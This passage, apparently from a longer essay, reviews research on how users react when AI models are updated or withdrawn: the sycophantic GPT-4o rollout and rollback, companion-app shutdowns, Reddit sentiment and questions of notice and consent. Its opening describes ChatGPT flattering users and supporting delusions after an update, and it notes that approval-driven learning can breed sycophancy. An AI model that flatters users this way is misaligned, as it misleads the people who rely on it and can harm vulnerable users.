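The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, but users noticed the change from the replies within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which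 took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with personality and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a version early, and announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It published these commitments within a week of the rollback, too early to know whether they would work.

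This case is closer to online adaptation than most provider updates are, because user feedback helped change the model. An assistant that learned from one person's thumbs-up ratings could become sycophantic too, and its user might approve of every step. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users. That is a good argument for personalisation, but an assistant that personalises itself by seeking approval needs some other signal to limit sycophancy.

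### Posts and reviews before and after a change

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 events between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship. In 11, a whole service, a character or a model disappeared. Most of the others limited how much people could chat or what they could chat about. Only four changed the underlying model while leaving the companion available. These four are the closest match to an assistant that learns.

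For 19 of the events, the researchers gathered 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 Reddit communities, covering the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after it. Software classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of words associated with grief. The statistical model was roughly

*daily level = baseline + earlier trend + background changes + jump at the event + change in trend afterwards*

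The researchers estimated the background changes using communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. After an average event, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds for stress by 5.8%. These are relative increases, so if 2% of posts had shown anxiety before the event, about 2.2% would show it afterwards. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval includes zero change.

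The jumps were larger when a company removed or severely restricted something people relied on to keep the relationship going, such as a model or a kind of conversation. In those cases, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further 45.6% and the odds of loneliness by a further 35.2%. Three of the four changes to an underlying model, including the sycophantic update, removed nothing of this kind. An assistant that changes its manner but keeps its functions may therefore cause less distress than one that disappears, though four events are too few to be sure.

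People don't object to every new model. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,063 Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral about the AI model it mentioned, then compared the share of each in equal periods before and after each release. The table shows the change in each share, in percentage points.

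| Release | Positive posts | Negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | −0.5 | +6.4 |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 |

Claude 4 came out with the general release of Claude Code, a programming tool, and much of the new discussion was about coding. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which many people wanted to keep. After DeepSeek R1, many of the complaints were about errors and downtime. The figures therefore reflect prices, access and new products as well as the models' behaviour. GPT-5.1 brought a partial recovery, mainly because complaints about GPT-5 declined rather than because of enthusiasm.

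App reviews are even harder to interpret. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, to the version available at the time of each review. Average ratings rose and fell between versions, and the falls were often larger than the rises. The researchers called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars. But the average change between versions was also about 0.3 stars, so a shock was not unusual.

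Among the 53,927 reviews with one or two stars, common phrases included "bring back old c ai" and "worse every update". Many other reviewers complained about advertisements, login failures or content filters. Angry and sad language was only slightly more common in negative reviews of shock versions. A provider can change the model on its servers without updating the app, so version numbers may not reflect the changes that matter most for predictability.

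### Who writes the posts

None of these three studies followed the same people before and after a change, so a shift in the figures can mean that people changed their minds or that different people started posting. For DeepSeek R1, Rahimzadeh and colleagues analysed 119 posts from before its release and 2,253 from after it, so most of the people who wrote the later posts had probably written none of the earlier ones.

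Attached or annoyed users are also more likely to post. Someone who uses an assistant to tidy spreadsheets may notice a change, adjust and never mention it. Do and colleagues added to this bias by including an event only if they found a documented negative reaction or people had lost access completely. Their results can help explain why some changes hurt more than others, but they can't show how often updates upset people.

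*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 Americans over six months with interviews, diaries and group discussions. The study recruited them through flyers, TikTok and community networks. All of them already used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, so the sample isn't typical of people at work.

### When the version has not changed

Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *My Boyfriend is AI*, analysed the 1,506 top-ranked posts in a Reddit community for people with AI partners. About 250 of the posts (16.7%) were mainly about model updates and loss. The researchers report that 22.2% of these described a companion's personality drifting while the version stayed the same, which would be about 56 posts, or 3.7% of the total. The 22.2% figure may be unreliable, because the five other topics in the group already add up to 100% and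 one of them also has a share of 22.2%.

One member wrote that their companion felt "kinda...different" after every break. Such reports could be correct even if the model's name hadn't changed. GPT-4o kept its name through several updates, and ChatGPT later began sending some emotional conversations to different models. A companion may also lose old messages from its memory, and its behaviour can shift during a long session. Ding and colleagues measured such shifts in coding assistants.

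Other reports of change are probably wrong. Someone who has just read about an update may mistake ordinary variation in a model's answers for a new personality. In the study by Mohanty and colleagues, people comparing face-recognition models often reported a change when there was none. A complaint about drift is good evidence that the person finds the assistant less predictable, but weak evidence that the system has changed. Regular canary prompts would be a better test if the user ran each one several times with the same memory and settings.

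### What people say they have lost

Some people complain that the assistant can no longer do a job. After GPT-5 arrived, users reported broken writing and coding routines and lost continuity between conversations. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the #Keep4o campaign against the replacement of GPT-4o and found that resistance came partly from this practical dependence and partly from emotional attachment. Even a more capable model can disrupt work that someone has built around the old one's behaviour, much as a more accurate adviser can make a team less accurate.

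Users also complain when an assistant loses its familiar manner. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had spent months building a romantic companion with GPT-4o, and described it as "lobotomized" after OpenAI withdrew the model. He tried to recreate it on another service and got "a xerox of a Xerox". De Freitas (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found a similar reaction when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. Users felt that their companion's identity had ended, although they could still talk to it.

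Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, suggests that some features, such as a shared joke or a way of responding to bad news, may matter much more than others in recognising a companion. Ru cites research on people caring for a spouse with dementia. The carers' sense that the relationship had been broken was linked to communication problems and difficult behaviour, but not significantly to overall cognitive decline. The theory is untested for AI. If it is right, an assistant could learn many new facts about its user without seeming different, but a small change in tone could make it seem like a stranger.

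Many users object to the timing of a change. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that complaints about forced upgrades rose after GPT-5 and overlapped heavily with complaints about removed features. Someone in the middle of a project may want the new model but prefer to switch later. Others object that they weren't told about the change. The companion app Chai introduced some restrictions that users discovered only when they hit a limit mid-conversation, and the explanation came later. Announcing the restrictions beforehand would have addressed that complaint, but users would still have lost access.

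People also try to undo the change themselves. Members of the AI-partner community save conversations, write instructions to bring back the old style, or ask a companion to describe its voice so they can reuse the description later. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied about 800 posts on lost or altered companions and found that people who thought the change was reversible often kept trying to fix it, while those who thought it was final tended to reflect and move on. However, the paper's summary table lists repeated repair attempts for nearly every kind of loss, so the distinction may be less clear than this finding suggests.

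### Notice, old versions and consent

Users had adequate notice in only 10 of the 30 events that Do and colleagues collected. Lack of notice made no clear difference to the immediate jump in distress. Afterwards, the odds of signs of depression grew about 1.4% a day faster where notice was missing, but the interval for this estimate also includes zero. The comparison is crude because the researchers divided notice only into adequate and inadequate, and counted a week's warning before the companion service Soulmate shut down as adequate.

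Some experimental evidence supports warning users. Do and colleagues cite a study in which people felt less loss at the end of an immersive AI interaction if they had known it was coming, especially if they were strongly attached. But a warning doesn't remove the loss. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that people held for Claude 3 models, which Anthropic shut off two months after announcing their retirement.

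An assistant that learns every day could announce only the changes that affect something its user relies on, such as the format of a weekly report. But it would first have to work out what the user relies on.

Keeping the old version available addresses more of the complaints. Users can finish their work, compare the two versions and switch when they are ready. Rahimzadeh and colleagues recommend this where possible. Do and colleagues also found that loneliness rose more when a company offered no practical help with the transition. The odds of loneliness jumped by a further 49.2% (interval 7% to 108%) and then fell faster, so at the estimated rates the difference would disappear after about ten days. But they counted exported conversations, refunds and farewell chats as help, as well as access to old models, so the benefit may not come from old models in particular.

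Access to the old version may also only postpone the loss. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests of August 2025, then retired it permanently in February 2026, according to *Abrupt Termination*, a clinician's newsletter. If Poonsiriwong and colleagues are right about repair attempts, a temporary return might encourage some people to keep waiting for another one. Half of the 30 events were responses to safety concerns, laws or other companies' rules, and in those cases keeping the old behaviour might defeat the purpose of the change.

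A saved copy of a personal adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so it is of little use once the provider retires that model. Notes are easier to move, but a new model may interpret them differently.

A provider could make a transition gradual by letting people use both versions for a while, so they can choose when to switch. It could also change one version in many small steps, which avoids a sudden break. But Ru predicts that small changes, each acceptable alone, could add up until the companion no longer seems the same. None of these studies compared a sudden change with a gradual one of the same size.

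Asking users to consent to a change would go further than notifying them of it. Vecchione and colleagues point out that users typically have no say in an update, no record of what changed and no way to decline it. Ru expects people to accept a change more readily if they took part in it, but the evidence for this is indirect. People who customise a robot feel more ownership of it and trust it more, but this doesn't show that they accept later changes more readily.

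Consent means little if users can't foresee what they are agreeing to, so an assistant could show its current and proposed replies to a few of the user's real requests and let the user choose. The examples would need careful selection, because participants in Solomon and colleagues' study often preferred a worse update when they saw it on an unhelpful board. Some changes also can't wait for users to decide. If OpenAI had asked each user before withdrawing its April 2025 update, those who most enjoyed the update's flattery might have kept it.
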